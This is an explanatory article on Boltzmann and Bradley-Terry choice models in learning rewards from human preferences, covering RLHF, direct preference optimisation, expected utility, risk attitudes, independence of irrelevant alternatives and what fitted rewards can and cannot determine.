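# Boltzmann choice models in learning rewards from human preferences, and what they imply for attitudes to risk

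## What do reward, utility and attitude to risk mean?

A Boltzmann choice model is the assumption that the probability of a person picking an option is proportional to the exponential of that option's reward, so people pick options with higher rewards more often, but not every time. Economists call this model logit, and machine-learning researchers call it softmax. In artificial intelligence, researchers mainly use it to estimate a number for each option from a record of people's choices, which are often inconsistent, and then train a system to obtain options with high numbers.

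The gaps between the numbers matter as well as their order, because the result of an action is seldom certain. If a system maximises the average of the numbers, those gaps determine how much risk of a bad result it will take for a chance of a good one. Decision theory, the study of how beliefs and desires should combine into choices, has terms for this that are older than machine learning.

### Reward and policy

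In reinforcement learning, a system improves its behaviour by trial and error, using a numerical signal called reward. A reward function gives a number to each action in each situation, and a policy gives the probability of taking each action in each situation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes the field as a culture of control, in which engineers usually take the objective as given and look for the policy with the highest expected return. The expected return is the sum of rewards, averaged over the possible outcomes according to their probabilities. For example, an action with a 20% chance of a reward of 4 and an 80% chance of 0 has an expected reward of 0.8.

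A designer can write down the reward for some tasks, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests, but for other tasks nobody can. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on training language models, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish side by side. A reader can say which is better, but there is no answer key to score them against.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, fills the gap with human judgement. It starts from a language model that has already learned to imitate written demonstrations, and then takes three steps:

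1. People compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to score responses so that the preferred ones tend to score higher. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which is the Boltzmann choice model for two options. The scores are the fitted reward.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model, now the policy, towards responses with high scores. Designers usually subtract a penalty, with weight η, for drifting away from the starting model.

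OpenAI's InstructGPT set this pattern in March 2022. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, judge that recipes changed more in the past year than in the three years before it. Open recipes of 2024 such as Tülu 3 trained on comparisons directly, without a separate reward model, and then added rewards for checkable answers. In January 2025, DeepSeek R1 made rewards for checkable answers the main part of its training. In this kind of training, a scoring function that returns a positive number for a correct answer and zero otherwise can replace the reward model, as Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains. In 2026, several developers, including DeepSeek, train a set of specialist models and merge them into one.

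Preference-based reward once made up most of the training recipe and is now one part of it. Lambert says that almost everyone who trains on preferences still reduces them to a chosen and a rejected response and fits them with the Bradley-Terry model. Many teams use feedback from another AI system in place of human preferences. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of a 2026 model's behaviour comes from preferences. Lambert and Timbers list training stages without measuring how much each contributes, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them.

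### Ordinal and cardinal utility

Utility, an older concept related to reward, is a number that represents how much a person wants an outcome. Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto and other economists doubted that such numbers could represent anything more than the order of a person's preferences. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a decision-theory textbook, gives their argument. If you choose tea over coffee, we learn that you rank tea higher, but not how much more you want it.

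An ordinal utility gives only the order of the options. A cardinal utility also gives meaning to the ratios of differences between them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If the three cities have cardinal utilities of 4, 3 and 0, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times as large as the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. The difference between ordinal and cardinal utility is easy to miss until the options involve chance.

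| Destination | Score | Score squared | Twice the score, plus 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Bangkok | 3 | 9 | 16 |
| Cardiff | 4 | 16 | 18 |

Every column ranks the cities in the same order, so the columns are interchangeable as ordinal utilities. Suppose the traveller can choose between Bangkok for certain and a lottery ticket with a 70% chance of Cardiff and a 30% chance of Amsterdam.

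| Option | Average score | Average squared score | Average of twice the score, plus 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangkok for certain | 3 | 9 | 16 |
| The lottery ticket | 2.8 | 11.2 | 15.6 |

Squaring the scores reverses the answer. The difference in score between Bangkok and Cardiff was a third of the difference between Amsterdam and Bangkok, but after squaring it is seven ninths, which makes the ticket worth having. Doubling the original scores and adding 10 keeps the ratio at one third, so the ticket is still not worth having. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit have different units and zero points, so it is meaningless to call 20 degrees twice as hot as 10, but the ratio between two temperature differences is the same on both scales.

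### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

The traveller's attitude to lotteries can show which column is right for her. Frank Ramsey had this idea in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version in 1944. We can offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and ask what chance of Cardiff would make it exactly as good as going to Bangkok for certain. If she says three quarters, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff, and the scores 0, 3 and 4 fit her. If she says nine sixteenths, the squared scores fit.

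The method presupposes that she ranks lotteries by their average utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved exactly when a person can be represented in that way. There are four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A.
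- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. No outcome is so terrible that even a minute chance of it spoils every gamble.
- Independence: if she likes B at least as much as A, that stays true when each comes mixed with the same chance of the same third thing.

(Some versions add that only the final probabilities matter, however many stages a lottery has.) Her preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that she weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility, Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ), is at least as high, where pᵢ is the probability of outcome xᵢ. The function u is called her von Neumann-Morgenstern utility. It is unique up to scale and an added constant, so any other function that represents her preferences in this way has the form a·u + b, with a greater than zero.

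Utility that is unique only in this sense has no absolute level and no common unit between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two travellers may both name three quarters, although one regards Cardiff as a dream come true and the other as the best of a bad lot. This matters wherever comparisons from many people are combined into one score.

The theorem covers one-off lotteries, whereas reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) applies the axioms to lotteries over whole sequences of events and adds the condition needed for utility to be a sum of rewards. The condition is that when two futures share the same opening, replacing it with a different shared opening never changes which future the agent prefers, even when the comparison is part of a larger lottery. The utility of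 a sequence is then the sum of the rewards along it. An agent whose preferences break this condition may still have a utility function, but a sum of rewards cannot express it.

Lambert says RLHF relies on the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem to justify a single numerical reward, but he thinks essentially none of the theorem's conditions hold in RLHF. People's preferences drift while they label, depend on framing, can be cyclic when the material is complex, and mix several concerns that must be reduced to one number. This is a lecturer's judgement rather than a measured result, and a score can be useful even if no theorem justifies it. Even if annotators satisfied every axiom, their labels would leave open how far apart the utilities of different texts are, because determining that requires choices between lotteries, and annotators compare definite pieces of text.

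### Risk aversion and the certainty equivalent

A coin flip that pays £100 or nothing pays £50 on average, but many people would accept a smaller sure amount in its place. A person's certainty equivalent for a gamble is the sure amount they find exactly as good as the gamble. If someone is indifferent between the flip and £25, their certainty equivalent is £25. A person is risk-averse if their certainty equivalent is below the gamble's average payoff, risk-neutral if it equals the average and risk-seeking if it is above.

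Expected utility theory explains risk aversion by the shape of the utility function. If the utility of x pounds is √x, a coin flip for £100 or nothing has expected utility ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5, the same as the utility of a certain £25. The curve flattens as money increases, so the second £50 adds less utility than the first, and a chance of winning the second does not make up for an equal chance of losing the first.

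The usual measure of how strongly the curve bends is the Arrow-Pratt coefficient, after the economists Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt:

A(x) = −u″(x) / u′(x)

Here u′ is the slope of the utility function at x and u″ is the rate at which the slope changes. The coefficient is zero for a straight line and positive for a curve that flattens. Dividing by the slope cancels the scale of utility, and taking derivatives removes any added constant, so the coefficient depends only on what the theorem fixes. To avoid a small gamble with no average gain or loss, a person would pay roughly half the coefficient times the variance. With square-root utility, the coefficient at £100 is 0.005. An even chance of winning or losing £10 has a variance of 100, so the formula gives 25p, which matches the exact answer to the nearest penny.

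### Risk in money and risk in utility

Caution about gambles seems different from a declining taste for extra money, though this account treats them as the same. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, the philosopher Lara Buchak separates the two with a pair of characters. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first but would rather have $50 for certain than risk ending up with nothing. Both turn down the coin flip for $100, and expected utility theory can represent both choices only with a flattening utility curve.

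Whether that misdescribes Bob depends on what utility is. If utility measures strength of desire, which is separate from his attitude to gambles, then the curve is wrong, because his desire for money grows in proportion to the amount. Many philosophers hold that utility is whatever quantity a person's choices maximise on average. On that view, there is no fact about Bob's utility beyond his choices that the curve could misdescribe, and nobody can be averse to risk in utility itself.

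Buchak's alternative adds a third ingredient to utility and probability. Take a gamble with a worse outcome x₁ and a better outcome x₂ that has probability p. Its value is

u(x₁) + w(p) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)]

where w, her risk function, runs from 0 to 1 and never falls as p rises. With w(p) = p this is expected utility. With w(p) = p², a person who values money in a straight line treats a half chance of improvement as if it were a quarter, and the $100 coin flip is worth $25 to him.

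Square-root utility and Buchak's formula with w(p) = p² both give a certainty equivalent of $25 for a coin flip between $0 and $100, so this gamble alone can't be used to tell them apart. If both prizes are $100 higher, square-root utility gives about $146 and Buchak's formula gives $125. They differ because the square-root curve bends less at higher sums, while the effect of the risk function stays the same when both prizes rise by the same amount.

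There is evidence that a utility curve alone cannot describe most people's attitudes to risk. Buchak cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin that an expected-utility maximiser who at every level of wealth declines an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 must also decline an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum at all, and hardly anyone is that cautious. *Risk*, a later chapter of the decision-theory textbook, gives a version of an older puzzle from the French economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a 19% chance of £1,200 to a 20% chance of £1,000, but also prefer £1,000 for certain to a gamble that pays £1,000 with probability 80%, £1,200 with probability 19% and nothing with probability 1%. No assignment of utilities to the sums of money yields both preferences. Buchak's theory can yield both. If utility is linear in money and w(p) = p², the first two options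 are worth about £43 and £40, and the second two are worth £1,000 and about £987.

Defenders of expected utility have two replies. One is that people who violate the axioms are irrational, since almost all such preferences can lead a person, through a series of choices, to a worse result than she could have had. The other is that the outcomes are underdescribed. If you care about having gambled when you could have played safe, then "nothing, after turning down a sure £1,000" is a different outcome from just "nothing" and can have a lower utility. *Risk* favours the second reply but acknowledges a problem with it. Once outcomes include how they came about, some of the lotteries needed to measure utility become impossible, because nobody can hold a lottery ticket for a prize obtained without gambling.

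### An agent that maximises expected reward

A standard reinforcement-learning agent has no counterpart to Buchak's risk function. It is risk-neutral in reward by construction, so any risk aversion or risk seeking it shows about outcomes in the world comes entirely from how the reward numbers are spaced.

*Risk* offers a choice between £100 for certain and a lottery with a 20% chance of £1,000 and an 80% chance of nothing. If nothing, £100 and £1,000 have utilities of 0, 1 and 4, the lottery's expected utility is 0.8, so the sure £100 is better. If the utility of £1,000 is 6 instead, the lottery's expected utility is 1.2 and the lottery is better, even though the order of the three outcomes is the same. The two options are equally good when the utility of £1,000 is 5.

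The same threshold applies when the outcomes are failure, an adequate result and an excellent result instead of sums of money. It determines whether an agent accepts the adequate result or gambles on a one-in-five chance of the excellent one. When the rewards come from a Boltzmann choice model, the reward for the excellent result can be 4 or 6, depending on how consistently people chose one certain outcome over another. The agent may therefore take the gamble even if no annotator was ever willing to.

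## How does a Boltzmann model turn choices into a reward function?

In the Boltzmann choice model, a person who faces n options with rewards r₁ to rₙ picks option i with probability

P(i) = exp(β rᵢ) / [exp(β r₁) + … + exp(β rₙ)]

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 all options are equally likely, and as β grows the probability of the best one approaches 1.

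With two options, A and B, the formula simplifies to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(B over A) = σ(β(r_B − r_A)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The same relation is simpler in terms of odds, the probability of choosing B divided by the probability of choosing A. The logarithm of these odds equals β(r_B − r_A), so each unit increase in r_B − r_A multiplies the odds by exp(β), about 2.72 when β is 1.

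| β × (reward of B − reward of A) | Probability of picking B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 5 | 99.3% |

Choices don't determine the zero point or the scale of the rewards. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on differences between rewards. Doubling every reward and halving β also leaves them unchanged. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, concludes that choice data identify only the product of β and the scale of the rewards, so a claim about the right β is meaningless until someone fixes that scale. The usual convention is to set β to 1 and one option's reward to 0, which is harmless as long as β is the same for every person and every question.

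### Fitting scores to comparisons

The standard way to find the scores is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the recorded answers as probable as possible. If w is the winner of a comparison and l the loser, the log-likelihood of a set of comparisons is

L = Σ log σ(r_w − r_l)

Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the person actually gave. To increase L, a computer follows its gradient, the rate at which L changes with each score. For a single comparison,

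∂L/∂r_w = 1 − σ(r_w − r_l)

∂L/∂r_l = −[1 − σ(r_w − r_l)]

1 − σ(r_w − r_l) is the probability that the model assigned to the losing answer being preferred. One update therefore raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by the same amount, which is larger when that probability was higher. *Conclusion*, the final chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, notes that the Elo rating system used in chess performs the same kind of update on the Bradley-Terry likelihood after each game.

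Suppose annotators compare three answers, and B beats A in 90% of comparisons while C beats B in 60%. We can set A's score to 0 and β to 1 and work out the rest:

1. The odds of B over A are 9 to 1, so B's score is ln 9 = 2.20.
2. The odds of C over B are 1.5 to 1, so C's score is ln 9 + ln 1.5 = 2.60.

B's score settles 2.20 above A's because the updates balance at that gap. The model gives B a 90% chance of winning there, so with a step size of 0.1, a win raises B's score by 0.01 and a loss lowers it by 0.09. Nine wins and one loss therefore cancel.

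We can also use the scores to predict how often people would choose C over A, a pair that nobody has compared. The odds should be 9 × 1.5 = 13.5 to 1, so C should win 93% of the time. If people then compare the two and C wins only 80% of the time, no three scores can reproduce all the results. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best fit gives A, B and C scores of 0, 1.66 and 1.82. These scores predict that B beats A 84% of the time, C beats B 54% and C beats A 86%, while the observed rates are 90%, 60% and 80%. The fit still produces three scores, so a designer who looks only at the scores won't notice the problem.

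If B beats A every time, a larger gap between their scores always makes the record more probable, so no finite gap fits best. Designers can prevent this by penalising large scores or by starting from a prior, a distribution of how plausible each reward function was before any choices. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes a Bayesian version in which the robot multiplies the prior by the probability of the observed choice under each reward function, and ends up with a probability for each candidate. This calculation is often intractable, so much work on reward learning keeps only the maximum-likelihood reward function.

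Language models add the problem that almost every response is new. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts a public chatbot leaderboard with a typical RLHF dataset. The leaderboard had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, with over 26,000 matches per model on average. In the RLHF dataset, each response appears in one comparison, so N responses come with N/2 comparisons, far too few to estimate a separate score for each. A neural network therefore computes the score from the text. Training updates the network's weights instead of a table of scores, so what it learns from one comparison carries over to similar texts.

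Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, the score differences from such a network converge to the true ones. The proof assumes that the true reward varies smoothly with the text's numerical representation and that people choose as the Bradley-Terry model says. The error bound gets worse for pairs with a very large gap in reward. When the probability of choosing the better response is close to 100%, a tiny error in estimating it becomes a big error in the score difference, so comparisons between responses of similar quality are more useful.

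### Three ways to justify the exponential

Many curves rise from 0 to 1, and the choice of the logistic curve needs a reason. The oldest one comes from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who published his choice axiom in 1959. It is the assumption that the ratio between the probabilities of picking two options stays the same whatever else is available. If someone picks tea twice as often as coffee when those are the only drinks, she must still pick tea twice as often as coffee when there is also juice. As long as no probability is zero, it follows that every option has a positive strength v, and that

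P(i) = vᵢ / (v₁ + … + vₙ)

If we define the reward as the logarithm of v, this is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. But the axiom doesn't imply that log v is a better measure of what the person wants than v itself.

Pitis fills this gap with a stronger assumption. He starts from values that already have a cardinal scale, fixed by the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and requires the ratio between two probabilities to depend only on the difference d between the two values. Call the ratio ψ(d). With three options, the ratio of the first to the second times the ratio of the second to the third must equal the ratio of the first to the third, so

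ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂)

The only increasing functions with this property are the exponentials exp(βd), with β > 0. The argument needs at least three options. If people only chose between two, any increasing curve would satisfy the assumption, and Pitis acknowledges that the assumption does not imply the exponential form for the pairwise comparisons common in RLHF. Multiplying the odds in the A, B and C example applies the same equation across pairs, so results for a third pair can contradict the model.

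The second justification is random utility. On each occasion, the person's utility for option i is rᵢ plus some random noise, and she picks the option with the highest total. Suppose the noise for each option is independent and follows the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve in which the probability of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x)). Writing vᵢ for exp(rᵢ) and V for the sum of all the v's, we can derive the choice probabilities:

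1. Each rival j has a total below x with probability exp(−vⱼ e⁻ˣ).
2. The probability density of option i's total at x is vᵢ e⁻ˣ exp(−vᵢ e⁻ˣ).
3. Multiplying these together gives vᵢ e⁻ˣ exp(−V e⁻ˣ), the density for option i having total x and beating all its rivals.
4. Adding this up over all values of x, with t in place of e⁻ˣ, gives ∫ vᵢ exp(−Vt) dt from zero to infinity, which is vᵢ/V.

That is the Boltzmann formula again, which for two options is the logistic curve. If the noise is s times as wide, β is 1/s.

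The psychologist L. L. Thurstone had proposed a similar model in 1927 with normally distributed noise. For pairs, the two models are hard to tell apart. Fitted to the 90% and 60% above, Thurstone's model predicts that C beats A 94% of the time, while the Bradley-Terry model predicts 93%. They differ more when one option nearly always wins. If D beats A in 99.9% of comparisons, the gap between A and D is 3.1 times the gap between A and B with Gumbel noise but only 2.4 times with normal noise. Estimating such a rate accurately would take thousands of comparisons, so data seldom show which model is right. Sun and colleagues give convenient mathematics as one reason for using the logistic curve.

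Random utility also leaves open where the noise comes from. Each person's answer may vary from one occasion to the next. In the version that Sun and colleagues set out for RLHF, each annotator has a fixed answer, and the randomness comes from drawing annotators with different biases. The formula is the same, but if C is chosen 60% of the time, this version takes that to mean that 60% of people prefer C, rather than that a typical person slightly prefers it.

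Jeon and colleagues give the third justification, which is based on satisficing, or accepting a good enough option instead of searching for the best. They suppose that the person's average reward falls short of the best available by a fixed amount ε, and that we know nothing else about how she chooses. Many sets of probabilities have that average. The principle of maximum entropy is to use the most spread-out one, because any other would assume information we don't have. We find it by maximising −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ while holding the average reward fixed. At the maximum, log pᵢ equals β rᵢ plus a constant, so pᵢ is proportional to exp(β rᵢ), with β chosen to give the required average. A smaller loss ε means a larger β.

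The three answers illustrate this. If someone chooses among A, B and C with β = 1, the model gives probabilities of 4%, 38% and 57%. Her average reward is 2.34, which is 0.27 below the best. If she chooses between only A and C with the same average loss, β must be 0.83. A person who accepts a fixed average loss therefore has a different β for each set of options. Reward learning normally uses one β throughout, so this argument supports the shape of the formula better than it supports the way researchers use it.

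Pitis counts the agreement between several such derivations as evidence that the Boltzmann form is important. It is weaker evidence that people choose this way, because none of the three derivations, from Luce's axiom, Gumbel noise and maximum entropy, involves observing anyone make a choice. The first two also start from nearly the same assumption, since John Yellott proved in 1977 that for three or more options with independent, identically distributed noise, Luce's condition holds only if the noise is Gumbel. The maximum-entropy argument is about what a modeller should assume when she knows very little.

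### Demonstrations as choices

People also reveal what they want by doing a task themselves. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out a reward function from such behaviour, and the Boltzmann model covers it if we treat a demonstration as one choice from a very large set. Write ξ for a trajectory, the full sequence of situations and actions. The probability of demonstrating ξ is then

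P(ξ) = exp(β r(ξ)) / Σ exp(β r(ξ′))

where the sum covers every trajectory ξ′ that the person could have taken. This is the model behind maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the gradient for each weight is, up to the factor β, the amount of that feature in the demonstration minus the average amount that the model expects. Suppose a person walks around a rug, and the model with its current weights expects 0.4 crossings of the rug on average. The update then lowers the weight on crossing the rug. As with comparisons, the size of the update depends on the gap between what happened and what the model predicted.

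Jeon and colleagues use a room with a rug to show why demonstrations can carry more information than comparisons. If two paths both reach the goal, a person's preference between them doesn't show how much the goal matters. A demonstration does, because the person could have taken many paths that never reach the goal. Jeon and colleagues also interpret other behaviour as a choice between options. For example, a person who switches a robot off chooses what it has done so far, followed by standing still, over what it was about to do.

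The drawback is that researchers don't observe the set of alternatives. Jeon and colleagues warn that a designer may specify the wrong set and so infer the wrong reward. If the robot assumes that a person could have taken a short cut through a door that was locked, it will infer that she dislikes the short cut. The sum over all trajectories is also usually too large to compute, so researchers approximate it, for example by sampling.

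When an option can lead to several trajectories, Jeon and colleagues' version of the Boltzmann model puts the average reward of those trajectories in the exponent. Under this model, people rank lotteries by expected reward, apart from random mistakes. A person with a risk function like the one in Buchak's theory does not choose that way, even when she makes no mistakes.

### Direct preference optimisation

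Direct preference optimisation, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It relies on the penalty, with weight η, that keeps the trained policy close to its starting model. Write π(y) for the probability that the trained policy gives response y to a prompt, and π₀(y) for the starting model's probability. The policy that maximises average reward minus the penalty is

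π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/η) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. This exponential comes from the penalty and has nothing to do with human error. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = η log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + η log Z

so any policy implies a reward for each response. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for both responses, so it cancels:

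P(w over l) = σ(η log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − η log[π(l)/π₀(l)])

Training then maximises the log-likelihood of the comparisons as before, but adjusts the policy's probabilities directly. Each update makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the starting model. The update is larger when the policy's implied rewards are higher for the rejected response.

Training without a reward model still relies on the assumption about how people choose. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) presents the Bradley-Terry model as the foundation of RLHF. The assumption can strongly affect the policy. If annotators prefer one response to another 90% of the time and η is 0.1, the fitted gap of 2.20 becomes 22 after dividing by η. At the optimum, the ratio between the two responses' probabilities is about 3.5 billion times what it was in the starting model. A trained policy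 can therefore be almost certain to give an answer that one annotator in ten would reject. In practice, training usually stops well before the optimum.

Pitis notes that only the ratio of the reward's scale to η affects the resulting policy. Doubling both the fitted rewards and η leaves the policy unchanged, so a designer needs to tune only one of them.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

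Luce's axiom is better known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. (It is different from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which is about mixing lotteries.) Its main attraction is that it makes choices simpler to describe. For ten options, describing how often a person picks each one from every possible subset takes 4,097 separate numbers without the axiom. With it, the description takes only nine differences between the ten options' scores.

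The standard objection goes back to a point the economist Gérard Debreu made in 1960. A commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half. The company then adds a blue bus that differs only in its paint. The axiom keeps the odds between car and red bus at 1 to 1, and the two buses are equally attractive, so each of the three options must have a probability of one third. More plausibly, she still drives half the time and splits the other half between the buses.

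In terms of random utility, the mistake is to treat the noise as independent across options. Whatever makes the commuter want to avoid the red bus on a rainy morning makes her want to avoid the blue one too. Correlations like this occur almost everywhere in text. Pitis imagines a language model choosing among 11 equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. The Boltzmann policy gives the paraphrases a combined probability of 91% and the different response 9%.

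The problem also arises with pairwise data, because a policy trained on comparisons between two responses still chooses among a vast number of responses. A demonstration is likewise a choice among a vast number of trajectories, many of them nearly identical. Pitis also reports a 2023 result by Xu and colleagues that a reward model based on the Bradley-Terry assumption systematically misranks responses when one category has many near-duplicates among the candidates. *Conclusion* adds that the axiom fails when different people or situations have different preferences, even if no options are duplicates.

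One reply is to keep the axiom but change the list of options, counting ten paraphrases as one response. This removes the distortion for buses that differ only in colour, but most texts are neither identical in meaning nor wholly unrelated, so there is no obvious way to decide which ones to count as the same response.

Another reply is to replace the model with the economist Daniel McFadden's nested logit, which puts similar options into groups, or nests. The Boltzmann formula with parameter β applies within each nest, and a second parameter μ, no larger than β, determines how much the number of options in a nest adds to its appeal. For the 11 responses, the odds of picking some paraphrase over the different response are 10 to the power μ/β. If μ equals β, this is the ordinary Boltzmann model, and a paraphrase is picked 91% of the time. If μ is half of β, the figure is 76%, and it approaches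 50% as μ/β approaches zero. Someone still has to choose the nests, and Pitis knows of no one who has developed RLHF with nested logit.

Luce wanted to describe how people choose, whereas Pitis defends the axiom as a design rule for how an artificial agent should choose. He argues that it is useful when the agent's actions are independent, because engineers can add or remove an action without recalibrating the relative probabilities of the others. He recommends against it for actions that resemble each other or come in groups.

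His full result requires a second, stronger condition, that the probability of picking an action depends only on how much value the agent would lose without it. The agent then values having options for their own sake, and a choice among n equally good actions is worth ln(n)/β more than any one of them. With β = 1, having ten paraphrases instead of one adds 2.30 in value, more than the gap between A and B in the earlier example. It is hard to see why anyone would value paraphrases this way, which fits Pitis's advice to apply the axiom only to independent actions.

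Pitis suggests recording how often a chooser picks each of two options, then checking whether the ratio changes when other options are added or removed. This test is easy to run on an artificial agent, but an ordinary preference dataset isn't enough to run it on people, because each annotator sees only two responses at a time. The data can show whether the odds multiply correctly across overlapping pairs, as in the A, B and C example, but testing whether a third response changes the odds between the first two would require showing people all three.

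## Is the fitted reward a cardinal utility?

A cardinal utility gives meaning to the ratios of differences between options, but researchers who call a utility cardinal can have any of three properties in mind:

- Uniqueness: the data determine the numbers up to scale and an added constant.
- Strength of preference: a bigger difference means that the person wants the better option more.
- Expected value: the average of the numbers ranks lotteries as the person does.

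By the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, a utility function of their kind is unique up to a positive affine transformation, and its expected value ranks lotteries in order of preference. Economists have long argued about whether it also measures strength of preference. Of these three properties, uniqueness is the easiest to defend for a fitted reward, but an agent that maximises expected reward relies on the expected-value property.

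### What unlimited comparisons determine

If people choose exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes and we can repeat every comparison as often as we like, we can learn β × r up to an added constant. This fixes the ratios between gaps in reward. In the earlier example, B beats A 90% of the time and C beats B 60% of the time, so the gap between A and B is 5.4 times the gap between B and C, whatever β is.

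This ratio is right only if β is the same for both pairs. If β was twice as high when people compared A with B, perhaps because that comparison was easier, the true ratio is 2.7.

β can also differ between people. *Relatively Rational*, a workshop paper, presents a method for annotators who share the same utilities but differ in how reliably they act on them. Suppose one annotator picks B over A at odds of 9 to 1 and another at odds of 3 to 1. Since ln 9 is twice ln 3, the first annotator's β is twice the second's. Without the assumption of shared utilities, the second annotator could be half as reliable or could care half as much about the difference, and the choices would look the same.

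### A separate constant for each prompt

In language-model training, people nearly always compare two responses to the same prompt. The loss in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) has the usual form. For a prompt x with chosen response y_c and rejected response y_r, the model's probability for the recorded answer is

σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

If we add any amount c(x) to the scores of all responses to prompt x, it cancels out of the choice probabilities. A dataset with 100,000 prompts therefore leaves 100,000 constants free, whereas a single set of options leaves only one. Suppose a reward model gives 3 to an answer about medicine and 1 to a poem. We can't conclude that the answer is better of its kind than the poem, because adding 5 to the score of every response to the poem's prompt would raise the poem's score to 6 without changing any predicted choice.

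*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* points out that because reward scores are relative, designers struggle to set a trustworthy threshold for an acceptable response. The paper addresses this by labelling some of the training data as good, normal or bad.

The free constants do little harm in ordinary RLHF, because the policy doesn't choose its prompt, and adding the same constant to the reward for every response doesn't change which one is best. The constants matter if an agent's actions affect which situation it will face next. For example, an assistant deciding whether to ask a question that leads to one of two very different conversations has to compare rewards across prompts. A trained network will output numbers for this comparison, but they come from its starting weights and how it generalises, since no annotator made the comparison.

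### Rewards in sequential tasks

A person demonstrating a task with many steps chooses an action in each situation, or state. One common version of the Boltzmann model assumes that she picks action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(β Q(s, a)). Here Q(s, a) is the expected total reward if she takes action a now and acts optimally afterwards. In this total, each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ below 1.

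Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterise which rewards can't be told apart by observing such behaviour. They let the reward for a step depend on the state, the action and the next state, and they find ambiguity that earlier analyses with simpler rewards missed. If we know β and γ, two kinds of change to the reward leave the policy unchanged.

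One is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function of the state. Suppose γ is 0.9, and Φ is 1 in a hallway and 0 everywhere else. A robot then gains 0.9 on entering the hallway and loses 1 on leaving it. If it leaves on the next step, discounting shrinks the loss to 0.9, which cancels the gain.

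The other change moves reward between an action's possible next states without changing the action's average reward. If an action leads to X or Y with equal probability, rewards of 4 for reaching X and 0 for reaching Y give the same policy as a reward of 2 for reaching either.

We can check that there are no other possibilities. Take two rewards that give the same policy:

1. In each state, their Q values can differ only by an amount φ(s) that is the same for all actions, because any other difference would change the odds between actions.
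2. The highest Q value in each state therefore also differs by φ(s).
3. Q(s, a) is the average immediate reward plus γ times the average of the highest Q value in the next state. The average immediate rewards must therefore differ by φ(s) minus γ times the average of φ(s′).
4. This is potential shaping with Φ = −φ. Anything left over averages to zero across the next states, which makes it a redistribution.

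Even with unlimited demonstrations, we learn the differences in Q between actions in the same state but not the rewards for single steps. The redistribution matters most for risk. A demonstrator who regards Y as much worse than X behaves like one who is indifferent between them, as long as both maximise the average and X and Y stay equally likely. If the action later leads to X 80% of the time, it is worth 3.2 under one reward and 2 under the other, and we can't tell from the old demonstrations which figure is right.

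### Answers that never vary

Under the Boltzmann model, we infer the size of the reward gap between two options from how inconsistently people choose between them. If people always choose the same option, no finite gap fits best, so we can recover only the order of the options. The size of the fitted gap then depends on the penalty the designer adds or on when training stops.

Suppose B wins every comparison with A, and the designer subtracts half the squared gap from the log-likelihood. The best gap depends on how many comparisons there were:

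| Comparisons, all won by B | Fitted gap |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 5.2 |

People's preference for B is the same in every row. The gap increases because more data outweigh the penalty.

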